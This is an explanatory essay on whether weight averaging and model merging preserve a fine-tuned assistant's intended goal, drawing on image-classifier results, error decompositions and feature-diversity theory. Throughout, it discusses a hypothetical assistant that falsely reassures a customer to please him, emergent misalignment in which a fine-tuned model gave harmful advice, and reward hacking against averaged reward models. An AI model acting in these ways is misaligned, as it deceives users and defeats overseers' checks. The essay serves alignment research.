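# Do theories of weight averaging predict whether a model keeps its intended goals after narrow fine-tuning?

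## What would it mean for weight averaging to preserve an intended goal?

A neural network uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a customer's question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. Fine-tuning is a second, usually much shorter round of training that adjusts the existing weights on a narrower dataset, so that a general model becomes good at a particular job. It can improve a model on the new data but make it worse on other data. Weight averaging is a family of techniques for reducing this side effect. A developer averages the weights of two or more related models, number by number, and runs the result as a single model.

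Much of the evidence that this works comes from image classifiers, where the aim is to preserve accuracy. Fine-tuning a language model assistant can change how it tends to behave, and possibly what its behaviour is directed at, without affecting its skills. Evidence that averaging preserves accuracy therefore doesn't establish that it protects against these changes.

### Interpolation

Write θ0 for the weights of the original model, before the fine-tuning in question, and θ1 for the weights afterwards. Interpolation builds a third model from the two:

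θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fine-tuned weights' share of the average. The formula gives the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1.

Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by each in turn. The original weights are (2, 1), so the network doubles its input. Fine-tuning changes them to (2.2, 1.2), and the network now multiplies its input by 2.64. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (2.1, 1.1), which multiplies the input by 2.31. Output averaging, which means running both models and averaging their answers, would multiply it by 2.32, which is almost the same, but would take twice the computation.

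The agreement depends on the two sets of weights being close. The weights (−1, −2) also double the input, but the midpoint between them and (2, 1) is (0.5, −0.5), which multiplies the input by −0.25. Averaging two networks that agree on every input can therefore produce a network that behaves differently from both. The same problem occurs in large networks, where interpolating between two that started training from different random weights typically yields a classifier no better than guessing. Fine-tuned models often avoid this problem because they share a starting point. When they do, the loss, which is the measure of error used in training, stays low along the straight line between them, a property called linear connectivity.

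### The image result

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, applied interpolation to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images on the web and their captions. CLIP can classify photographs with no further training, by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picking the best match. The researchers fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then tested it on ImageNet and under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. Their five shifted test sets held freshly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches, objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photographs that an older network had got wrong (ImageNet-A). For the version of CLIP known as ViT-B/16, with α = 0.5, the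 accuracies in per cent were:

| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted test sets by more than 4. The interpolated model beat both the original and fine-tuned models on every test set. By comparison, choosing between the two models at random for each input would give the mean of their accuracies, which is about 56% on the shifted sets, seven points below the interpolated model.

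In the same paper, two fine-tuning runs whose learning rates (the size of each training step) differed by a factor of ten were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift. This bears on goals because one could not tell from scores on the fine-tuning task which run had learned something that would carry over.

There are two competing explanations for the gains from weight averaging. One is that averaging lowers variance and keeps the model close to its original weights. The other, proposed by Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, is that averaging gives the model a wider mix of features. Both explanations grew out of work on classifiers, where every input has a right answer and the only question is how often the model gives it.

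### Abilities, dispositions and goals

An ability is something a model can do, while a disposition is a stable tendency in what it does, such as refusing harmful requests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "capability" and "propensity". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the chance of success on a task as rising steadily with ability. For a disposition they use a hill-shaped curve, the product of a rising and a falling logistic curve, so that success is likely only inside a band. In their example, an agent chooses between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, and both reckless and over-cautious agents choose badly. Halving the strength of a disposition through averaging therefore need not halve the chance of success. If averaging brings an assistant's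 tendency to refuse halfway back down to an earlier level, that tendency might be inside the band or outside it.

A goal is a stronger thing to attribute to a model than a disposition, because it has to explain competent behaviour in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that needs no access to the model's internals. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, with no tuning at all, the behaviour can pass for solving that task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, three things hold:

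- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

In their running example, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert who always knew that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, following the partner and collecting repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than of its goal.

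Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) set a stricter standard in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They say a model plans towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured outcome. Whether a model meets this standard depends on what happens inside the network, so behaviour alone can provide only indirect evidence.

### A support assistant

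Suppose a computer maker takes a general assistant, already trained to be helpful and honest, and fine-tunes it on past support conversations. In every conversation, the customer's problem was solved and the customer left pleased. The intended goal is to solve customers' problems, because that is what the developers wanted the behaviour to achieve, both in training and beyond it. Pleasing customers is a proxy goal, meaning a different aim that fits the training data equally well but leads to different behaviour in other situations.

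The intended goal and the proxy lead to different replies when a customer with a failed disk asks for reassurance that his photographs are safe, but they are not. An assistant that pursues the intended goal tells him so and explains what a recovery service might manage, while one that pursues the proxy sends a comforting reply and probably earns a high rating for it. If the same assistant diagnoses the fault correctly when a technician asks, a loss of ability doesn't explain its reply to the customer. A single comforting reply would still be weak evidence of a goal, since it might only reflect a habit of soft wording. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant found quite different ways of pleasing people in situations unlike its training. Telling the two goals apart requires tests designed for that purpose.

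Customer satisfaction is never misleading in this dataset, so the two goals fit the data equally well. Ngo and colleagues describe a related case in which the reward favours the wrong goal, because human supervisors sometimes reward answers on the basis of false beliefs and a model earns more reward by being convincing than by telling the truth. When two goals fit equally well, Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the biases of the learning process and to chance effects such as the random starting weights. A fine-tuned assistant has a more informative starting point than random weights, and interpolation moves it back towards that starting point, which is the main reason to hope that the technique might help.

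The shift in the example also differs from most of what the image study measured. A sketch of a lemon is mainly a diversity shift, in which a new kind of input appears but the right answer stays the same. The failed disk is a correlation shift, in which a cue that went with the right answer in training, here a satisfied customer, no longer does. Real test sets mix the two, and a method that handles sketches may not handle the failed disk.

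### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, a well-studied relative of this example, is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests answered with vulnerable code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested users electrocute themselves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing had this effect. The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but cites work that found none in the open model Qwen3-32B. Domingues and colleagues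 count a case as emergent misalignment only if both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the training domain and lost ability does not explain the change. Such tests measure a disposition, and they start from harmful training data, whereas the support conversations are harmless.

### Two kinds of success

"Preserving" a goal could mean keeping what the original model had or ending up better than either endpoint. For example, if the original assistant breaks unwelcome news in 90 of 100 test cases and the fine-tuned one in 30, an interpolated assistant that does so in 80 has a retention (the share of the earlier behaviour that remains) of 80/90, or 89%. One that does so in 95 has beaten both endpoints, as CLIP did. If a model with no relevant training already scores above zero, as it would by guessing on a yes-or-no test, that score has to be subtracted from both figures before calculating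 retention. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) makes this correction in its own measurements.

Setting α to 0 retains everything but teaches the assistant nothing about support, so a retention figure means little without a measure of how much of the new skill survives. Beating both endpoints can also mislead. An interpolated assistant might solve more problems overall than either parent, because it combines their knowledge, and still comfort the owner of the dead disk more often than the original would have. The theories of weight averaging were developed mainly to explain why averages generalize so well, while a developer worried about goals would be happy with retention.

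### Three operations

Researchers use "averaging" and "merging" for procedures that should affect a proxy goal differently. The differences are visible if we write δ = θ1 − θ0 for the change that fine-tuning made.

Interpolation with the original model gives θ0 + αδ. This shrinks the whole change by the same factor α, including both the product knowledge and any new tendency to please.

Averaging several fine-tuned models gives θ0 + (δ1 + … + δk)/k, where each δ is the weight change from a separate run. Changes on which the runs disagree partly cancel, but a change common to all of them keeps its full size. If every run on the support data drifted toward pleasing customers, the average would too. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested averaging on 72 fine-tuned copies of a CLIP model. The copy with the best ImageNet accuracy scored 80.38% there and 47.83% on the shifted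 sets, while the average of all 72 scored 79.97% and 51.45%. A selective version, which adds a model only if doing so does not lower accuracy on held-out data, scored 81.03% and 50.75%. This filter would not help the computer maker if the held-out conversations came from the same source as the rest, because both goals would still score equally well on them.

The third procedure mixes in an unrelated adapter. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen, and scaling it down amounts to interpolating toward the original model. Zhou and Rodolà instead blended one adapter with a second that was random or came from a different task. With α as the share of the first adapter (they write λ for the share of the second), the result is θ0 + αδ + (1 − α)δ′, where δ′ is the second adapter's change, rescaled to match the first in size. If a behaviour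 fades in such a blend, the cause may be that δ shrank or that δ′ interfered with it. Their random adapters help separate these causes, but they did not test interpolation of a whole model's weights, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

### What the original model must already have

Interpolation moves a model back toward θ0, so it can restore an intended goal only if the original model had that goal. Wortsman and colleagues note in their image study that, similarly, interpolating with a pre-trained model makes sense only if that model can already attempt the task without fine-tuning. A weak attempt was enough to improve accuracy on a satellite-image task, where worst-region accuracy was 23.8% for the original CLIP, 46.0% for the fine-tuned model, and 49.5% for the model midway between them.

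The choice of θ0 probably matters more for goals. A language model trained only to predict text may have learned a lot about disks without acquiring a settled tendency to solve anyone's problem, so the sensible θ0 is the assistant its developers had already trained to be helpful and honest. Even that assistant may not have the intended goal. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, behaved as though its goal was to be informative even when the information was harmful. Interpolating a later fine-tune back toward such a model would tend to restore this flaw along with the rest of its behavior.

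## What does the variance and locality account predict about a proxy goal?

The variance and locality account comes from an equation for the error of an averaged model. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) splits that error into four parts and examines which of them averaging reduces. The equation describes models produced by the same kind of training, so it applies directly to an average of several fine-tuned models. Interpolation between an original model and a fine-tuned one needs a separate calculation.

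### Four parts of the error

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model M times, varying only details such as the order of the data and the learning rate, and then averages the M sets of weights. Take an input whose right answer is y, and measure error as the squared difference between the model's output and y. Over all the ways the runs could have turned out, the expected error of the averaged model is

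bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + a locality term

The bias is the difference between the right answer and the mean output of all possible runs. Variance measures how much individual runs vary around that mean, and covariance measures how much two runs tend to deviate from it in the same direction. The locality term grows with the square of the distance between the individual runs' weights and their average.

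For example, suppose the right output is 0 and the runs' outputs have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04. A single run then has an expected error of 0.3² + 0.04 = 0.13. Leaving the locality term aside, an average of ten runs whose outputs vary independently has an expected error of 0.09 + 0.004 = 0.094. If the covariance between runs is 0.03, the error is 0.121, which is hardly better than one run. Adding more runs never brings the error below 0.09, because the bias term does not depend on the number of runs.

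Covariance can't exceed variance, so apart from the locality term, an average never has a higher expected error than a typical member. The covariance term should have a plus sign, because agreement between runs raises the error of their average. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), which applies the decomposition to medical images from different hospitals, gives it a minus sign.

### What closeness contributes

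The first three terms come from older work on output averaging. Ramé and colleagues extended them to weight averaging by proving that the two kinds of averaging give nearly the same output when the models' weights are close together. The proof approximates each model's output as the output of the weight-averaged model plus a correction proportional to the displacement of that model's weights from the average. These displacements sum to zero, so the corrections cancel, and the remaining difference between the two kinds of averaging depends on the squared distance from the average.

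The network that multiplies its input by two weights shows the cancellation exactly. The weights (2, 1) and (2.2, 1.2) each lie 0.1 from their midpoint in both coordinates. Averaging the two products cancels the terms proportional to 0.1, so the gap between the averaged outputs (2.32) and the output of the averaged weights (2.31) is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Halving the distance would cut the gap to a quarter. For (2, 1) and (−1, −2), the distance is 1.5 and the gap is 2.25, which is why the averaged weights gave −0.25 instead of 2.

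Weight averaging also depends on locality in real networks. Ramé and colleagues trained classifiers on clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects from the OfficeHome collection, and tested them on artistic images of the same objects. When 20 runs shared a starting point and used similar training settings, averaging their weights gave 67.3% accuracy and averaging their outputs gave 66.1%. When the settings varied widely, weight averaging fell to 56.6%, while output averaging fell only to 64.3%. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that language models built on different base models need their neurons matched up before merging. Experiments would have to measure whether models that behave differently under distribution shift stay close enough for weight averaging to work.

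In this account, averaging requires locality to work, but locality does not affect whether the behaviour that survives is the intended one.

### Which shifts raise bias and which raise variance

Ramé and colleagues tie variance to diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear. Their result covers very wide networks, which behave like a standard statistical model called a Gaussian process, and it assumes that training examples are about equally large and not very similar to each other. Under those conditions the variance on the test inputs equals

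(n/2λ) × MMD² + terms that do not depend on the shift

where n is the number of training examples, λ is the similarity of a training example to itself, and MMD is a measure of the distance between the training inputs and the test inputs. The further the new inputs lie from the old ones, the less the training data constrains the output and the more the runs disagree. The right answers appear nowhere in this formula. The assumptions are strong, so it is better read as an explanation of the tendency than as a way to calculate the variance of a particular assistant.

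The result for bias requires fewer assumptions. If the runs' mean output fits the training data almost perfectly, the squared bias on new data consists of two parts and a small remainder. The first part is correlation shift in a strict sense, where an input that could have occurred in training now has a different right answer. The second, which the paper calls support mismatch, is the error on inputs that could not have occurred in training. The training data doesn't determine the runs' mean output on those inputs, so it may be badly wrong.

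These results imply that averaging should help with sketches and paintings but not when a misleading cue becomes associated with a different label. The first prediction has good support. On the artistic OfficeHome images, a single run scored 62.9%, averaging checkpoints from one run scored 65.0%, averaging 20 separate runs scored 67.3% and averaging 60 runs scored 67.7%. Separate runs make more varied mistakes than checkpoints from one run, so lower covariance would produce this ordering. Across five collections of images in which diversity shift dominates, averaging 60 runs raised mean accuracy from 65.6% to 68.0%.

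Ramé and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that averaging works because it finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. They used a training method designed to find such regions. It found solutions about as flat as averaging did, but it scored only 63.5% on the artistic images, and adding it to each of the 20 runs lowered the score of their weight average from 67.3% to 66.7%. The method also made the models' mistakes more alike, which under the variance account is a reason to expect a smaller gain from averaging.

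### Coloured digits

For the other half of the prediction, Ramé and colleagues used ColoredMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which colour goes with the label to a degree that differs between subsets. In one subset colour points to the right label 90% of the time, in another 80%, and in the last only 10%, so that there it usually points to the wrong one. They trained on two subsets and tested on the remaining one. The accuracies in per cent, by the subset used for testing, were:

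| Method | Colour right 90% of the time | Colour right 80% | Colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single run of 20 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 |
| Weights of 20 runs averaged | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 |
| Weights of 60 runs averaged | 69.3 | 72.3 | 10.3 |
| Outputs of 20 runs averaged | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 |

The last column is the closest thing here to a proxy goal. A classifier that used colour and ignored shape would score 10% on that subset, and every method scored about 10%. Averaging 60 runs did no better than picking one. Averaging the outputs also failed, so distance between the weights can't explain the result. The runs had evidently learned the same cue, so averaging had almost nothing to cancel.

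The researchers also tried choosing models by their accuracy on the test subset, where colour was misleading. A developer normally can't do this. A single run chosen this way reached 21.5% on that subset, but the uniform average of 20 runs stayed at 10.6%. IRM and Fishr, two training methods that favour cues whose link to the label stays constant across subsets, rose from about 10% to 58.5% and 58.9% when models were chosen this way. Access to examples where colour and the correct label disagreed improved accuracy far more than averaging did.

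Colour is a cue in a classifier, not a goal, so the experiment is relevant to goals only because the same algebra applies to both. Also, all the averaged models had trained on the misleading data, whereas interpolation would include an original model that already recognised digits by shape.

### When every run learns to please

The error in the failed disk case comes from support mismatch, because the customer-support conversations used for training include no customer who would be happier with a falsehood. It is only loosely a correlation shift, since the right answer hasn't changed for any input in the training data. Weight averaging still doesn't fix the error, because support mismatch is also part of the bias.

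Suppose the assistant's reply scores 0 if it tells the customer the truth and 1 if it falsely reassures him. If every run learns to please customers, the bias is 1 and there is no variance for averaging to reduce.

The outcome is different if chance decides which goal a run picks up. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of learning to please and otherwise learns to solve problems. The bias is then 0.3 and the variance 0.21, so a single run has an expected error of 0.3 and an average of ten independent runs has an expected error of 0.09 + 0.021 = 0.111. Averaging therefore works well against a proxy goal that individual runs pick up by chance. Shah and colleagues named both the biases of the learning process and chance effects as causes of goal misgeneralization, and the account predicts that averaging reduces only the error due to chance. Fine-tuning runs on the same conversations, from the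 same original assistant, share most of what would push them toward one goal or the other, so the case where averaging helps little seems more likely.

Experiments on small language models support the distinction. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They planted shortcuts in part of the training data, using special symbols whose presence or order revealed the label. In one test, two models learned a common shortcut and one each of their own. When the two models were averaged equally, the common shortcut remained with a small drop in accuracy, while the models' own shortcuts largely disappeared. Averaging six models with six different shortcuts removed nearly all of the shortcuts and slightly improved performance on ordinary reviews.

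One of their results fits the equation less well. Two models both scored perfectly on the reviews made for a certain shortcut, but they used different rules, one of which was more general and happened to cover the other. Averaging their outputs should have preserved the score, but averaging their weights lowered accuracy at points partway between the two models. The likely reason is that the two rules used different weights, in which case the locality term caused the drop. For the computer maker, this means that runs which all please customers, but through different internal mechanisms, might lose some of that tendency when averaged. That loss would be fortunate, but it would come from a failure of the approximation, and the theory doesn't guarantee it.

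Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, applied the same reasoning to the training of assistants. They averaged the weights of several reward models, which score an assistant's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. In a summarization task, a language model trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. They attribute the gain to averaging keeping what the runs have in common and weakening the labelling errors that each run memorized differently. They also observe that tired or confused labellers fall back on simple criteria such as length and politeness. If most labellers do this, every reward model will learn it, and averaging will keep it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that weight-averaged reward models still rewarded a bias present in their shared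 training data.

Output averaging has the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that a language model can exploit a group of reward models when they all make similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a geometric account in which averaging cancels the part of the error on which the judges disagree but leaves the part they share open to exploitation. It also notes that groups work best when their members already differed before they became reward models. Weight averaging can't easily use this variety because it needs models with a common origin, which makes them more likely to share a flaw.

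Even separately built models can make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If a correlation of 0.77 held for the scatter in the equation, averaging three models would remove only about 15% of their variance, compared with two thirds for independent models. This estimate is rough because errors measured across questions mix covariance with shared bias, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

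### Why interpolation needs its own calculation

The theorem assumes that all the averaged models are drawn from the same distribution, as 20 runs with randomly chosen settings would be. The original assistant and the fine-tuned one don't meet this assumption because they were trained differently. They may have quite different biases, so no single bias term covers both.

Ramé and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with checkpoints from one training run, since later checkpoints have had more training than earlier ones. They treated the checkpoints as if they were drawn in random order, which gives each draw the same distribution and leaves the average unchanged. One could do the same with an original and a fine-tuned model at α = 0.5, but the typical member would then be one of the two models picked at random. The guarantee that an average does no worse than its typical member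 would mean only that the midpoint does no worse than that random pick. The computer maker already has the original assistant and needs to know whether the midpoint is better than it.

The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a published result. Let the score now be 0 when a reply is as reassuring as the facts allow, 1 when it is full false reassurance, and negative when it is needlessly gloomy. On a given input the original model misses the right score by b0 on average and the fine-tuned model by b1. Their variances are v0 and v1, and their covariance is c. If the weights are close enough for output averaging to be a good approximation, the interpolated model's miss is (1 − α) times the original's plus α times the fine-tuned model's. Squaring this and taking the expectation gives

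error = ((1 − α)b0 + αb1)² + (1 − α)²v0 + α²v1 + 2α(1 − α)c

The slope of this curve at α = 0 is 2[b0(b1 − b0) − (v0 − c)]. A small step away from the original therefore reduces the error only if

v0 − c > b0(b1 − b0)

The left side is the part of the original model's random error that the fine-tuned model does not share and can help cancel. The right side is the error added by taking on some of the fine-tuned model's bias.

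Suppose the original is slightly too reassuring, with b0 = 0.1, and the fine-tuned model has largely adopted the proxy, with b1 = 0.8. Set both variances to 0.04 and the covariance to 0. The left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.07, so no amount of interpolation improves on the original. If the original is nearly unbiased, with b0 = 0.02, the right side falls to 0.0156 and a small step does help. The expected errors are:

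| Share of fine-tuned weights (α) | b0 = 0.1 | b0 = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0404 |
| 0.035 | 0.0528 | 0.0395 |
| 0.1 | 0.0617 | 0.0424 |
| 0.25 | 0.1006 | 0.0712 |
| 0.5 | 0.2225 | 0.1881 |
| 1 | 0.6800 | 0.6800 |

In the second case the best α is about 0.035, where the error is 2% lower than the original's. Above an α of about 0.07, the original has the lower error. A model with 3.5% of the fine-tuning would probably know very little about disks, so the computer maker could not use this improvement.

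Assuming a covariance of 0 also favors interpolation, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and the fine-tuned model probably inherits many of the original's accidental errors. If it inherits all of them and adds independent errors of its own, c equals v0 and the left side of the condition is 0. With b0 above 0, interpolation can then help only if fine-tuning reduced the bias, but a proxy goal increases it.

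Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, analysed the same pairing for CLIP under simpler assumptions. They set a constant bias term to zero and, in their main derivation, treated the two models' remaining errors as independent. The best share for the fine-tuned model is then v0/(v0 + v1), which also follows from the equation above when b0, b1 and c are all 0. With equal variances, that share is one half. Under shift the fine-tuned model's errors grow, so its best share should fall. This matches their results for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, where accuracy was highest at α = 0.5 on ImageNet and at α = 0.3 on the shifted test sets. Their theory suits a fine-tuned classifier that makes scattered mistakes on sketches, but it doesn't cover a fine-tuned assistant that makes the same mistake every time.

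The other way an interpolated model can beat both the original and the fine-tuned model is if their biases are in opposite directions. Suppose the original assistant is too gloomy, with b0 = −0.2, and the rest of the example stays the same. The best α is then about 0.22, where the error is 0.027, compared with 0.08 for the original and 0.68 for the fine-tuned model. The two models could well have opposite biases in tone, but they can't in how often they lie about the disk, because the right rate is zero and neither can lie less often than that.

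### Predictions for retention and for beating both endpoints

If every run has learned to please customers, the account predicts that averaging several fine-tuned assistants will not recover the intended goal. The average should retain about as much of that goal as a single fine-tuned assistant does. A clear recovery would be evidence against the account, unless the runs turned out to use different internal mechanisms, as in the BERT experiment, to please customers.

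Interpolation should give partial retention. If the two assistants' scores for breaking unwelcome news are again 90 and 30 out of 100, a straight-line mixture would score 60 at the midpoint, a retention of 67%. The mixture may retain more of the new skill than that. CLIP's midpoint kept all of the fine-tuned model's gain on ImageNet, and variance reduction is a plausible reason. The computer maker could therefore find that halving the weight change from fine-tuning halves the tendency to please but sacrifices little product knowledge. That would be a useful trade, even though the original assistant would still be more honest.

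Measured retention could differ considerably depending on whether one counts replies or probabilities. If the original model gives false reassurance with a probability of 10% and the fine-tuned model with a probability of 80%, the straight-line midpoint is 45%. An assistant that always gives its most likely reply still tells the truth at that midpoint, and starts to mislead the customer only once the fine-tuned model's weight, α, passes about 0.57. Retention measured by replies can therefore look complete when the underlying tendency has moved halfway to the proxy. A test of the account should record the probabilities as well as the replies.

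An interpolated assistant is much less likely to beat both endpoints on the failed-disk cases. It could do so only if the original assistant made random errors that the fine-tuned one does not share, and if those errors outweighed the bias imported from the fine-tuned one. An original that reliably tells customers the truth has few such errors to remove. If an interpolated assistant were still clearly more honest than a reliable original, lower variance would be a poor explanation, and a wider mix of features would be the next one to consider.

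## What does the feature-diversity account predict about a proxy goal?

A feature, in this account, is any property of an input that a model uses to choose its output. Lin and colleagues divide features into two kinds. Invariant features, such as an animal's shape, go with the right answer everywhere. Spurious features, such as the ground the animal stands on, go with the right answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. Much earlier work tried to make models use only invariant features. Lin and colleagues argue that averaging helps because the averaged model uses more spurious features than either of the original models, so each one has less influence, and they seldom all point to the same wrong answer.

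The feature-diversity account gives more reason for hope than the variance account in one respect, because it allows an averaged model to be right where both original models are wrong. Averaging might therefore recover an intended goal that neither model reliably pursues.

### How two wrong models can average to a right one

Suppose that in the training photographs camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. One model learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. Both classify every training photograph correctly. They then meet a brown dog on grass, and give these scores:

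| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first model answers "cow" and the second "camel", but their average correctly answers "dog". This happens because both models give "dog" some support, while their support for wrong answers is split between "cow" and "camel".

Lin and colleagues looked for such cases in the interpolated CLIP model by sorting the test images by whether the original, fine-tuned and interpolated models classified them correctly. On every test set, the original and fine-tuned models were both right and the interpolated model wrong for only about 0.5% of images. It was much more common for both to be wrong and the interpolated model right, especially under distribution shift. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the net gain from these two kinds of cases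 was larger than the interpolated model's whole advantage over the better of the other two models.

It could be larger only because the interpolated model did worse elsewhere. On some test sets, the interpolated model did worse than the better parent on the images where exactly one parent was right. That group matters more for goals, since developers mainly worry about cases that the original assistant handles well and the fine-tuned one handles badly.

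Independent random errors in two models' scores would sometimes make two wrong models average to a right one, so such cases don't prove that the models use different features. Lin and colleagues also produced heat maps of the image regions that influenced each model. The original and fine-tuned models relied on different regions, and the interpolated model used a wider set, which the feature-diversity account explains better than random error alone.

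### Counting the features

The mathematical version of the account assumes three classes and unlimited training data, which rules out errors caused by a small sample. Each learned feature adds one point to the class it indicates, and the network predicts the class with the most points. Invariant features always indicate the right class. Under distribution shift, each spurious feature stays reliable with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it indicates one of the three classes at random. It therefore indicates each wrong class with probability p/3.

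Suppose two networks have each learned two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. A single network fails if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which then wins by three points to two. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the right class ties at two points and wins half the time. At p = 0.9, the first case has probability 5.4% and the second 16.2%, so the network's accuracy is 1 − 0.054 − 0.081 = 0.865.

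The average of the two networks has four invariant and six spurious features. A wrong class now needs at least five of the six to win outright. The accuracy is

1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

or 0.973 at p = 0.9. The paper's first proposition gives the single network's accuracy as 1 − p³/9, or 0.919, but the proof and simulations in the same paper support 1 − 5p³/27, which is 0.865. The corrected figure makes the gain from averaging larger.

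For networks with many features, accuracy rises with the ratio

(n_v + (1 − p)n_s) / √n_s

where n_v is the number of invariant features and n_s the number of spurious ones. The top of the ratio is the right class's expected lead, which grows in proportion to the number of features. The bottom reflects random scatter, which grows only as the square root. Averaging two networks with equal numbers of features and none in common therefore multiplies the ratio by √2.

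This benefit disappears if one network is much worse than the other. A network with five invariant and 20 spurious features has a ratio of 1.57 at p = 0.9. Averaging it with an equally good network raises the ratio to 2.21, but averaging it with a network that has 20 spurious features and no invariant ones lowers it to 1.42. If fine-tuning on support conversations left the assistant with no features that track whether the customer's problem is really solved, the account would predict that averaging it with the original assistant produces a model worse than the original.

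### Digits with many cues and digits with one

Lin and colleagues tested the account on two sets of handwritten digits. In MultiColorMNIST, each image has 32 coloured patches, and in training the colour of every patch reveals the digit. SingleColorMNIST gives all the patches the same colour, so there is only one spurious cue. In the test images each cue takes a random colour with probability p. The researchers trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They did not average weights, because they had no suitable pre-trained model for these images. The accuracies in per cent were:

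| p | 32 cues: better network | 32 cues: average | One cue: better network | One cue: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.6 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 49.3 | 55.3 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

With 32 cues, the average beat both networks at every level of shift in the table. Blacking out one patch at a time showed that the two networks relied on different patches. Averaging 16 networks raised accuracy at p = 0.8 further, from 49.3% to 64.9%.

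With one cue, averaging either two or 16 networks brought no gain. Every network had learned to rely on colour, as in the ColoredMNIST experiment of Ramé and colleagues. Their scores at the four values of p were almost exactly the 55%, 37%, 28% and 19% that a network ignoring shape would get.

A proxy goal that training reinforces throughout, as the support conversations reinforce pleasing customers, resembles the single-cue case. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) describes a kind of error that averaging can undo. Some of its experiments trained networks on photographs with many wrong labels. During training, the networks' predictions fluctuated much more on the mislabelled images than on the others, so averaging weights from different points in a run reduced memorization of those labels. Nothing in the support data would make a tendency to please customers fluctuate in this way.

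Training for variety may not solve the problem either. A common method gives each new model extra training on the examples that earlier models got wrong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this is likely to create further spurious correlations when the earlier models make few or no mistakes. An assistant that pleases customers makes no mistakes on the support data, so the method has no examples it can use to separate the two goals.

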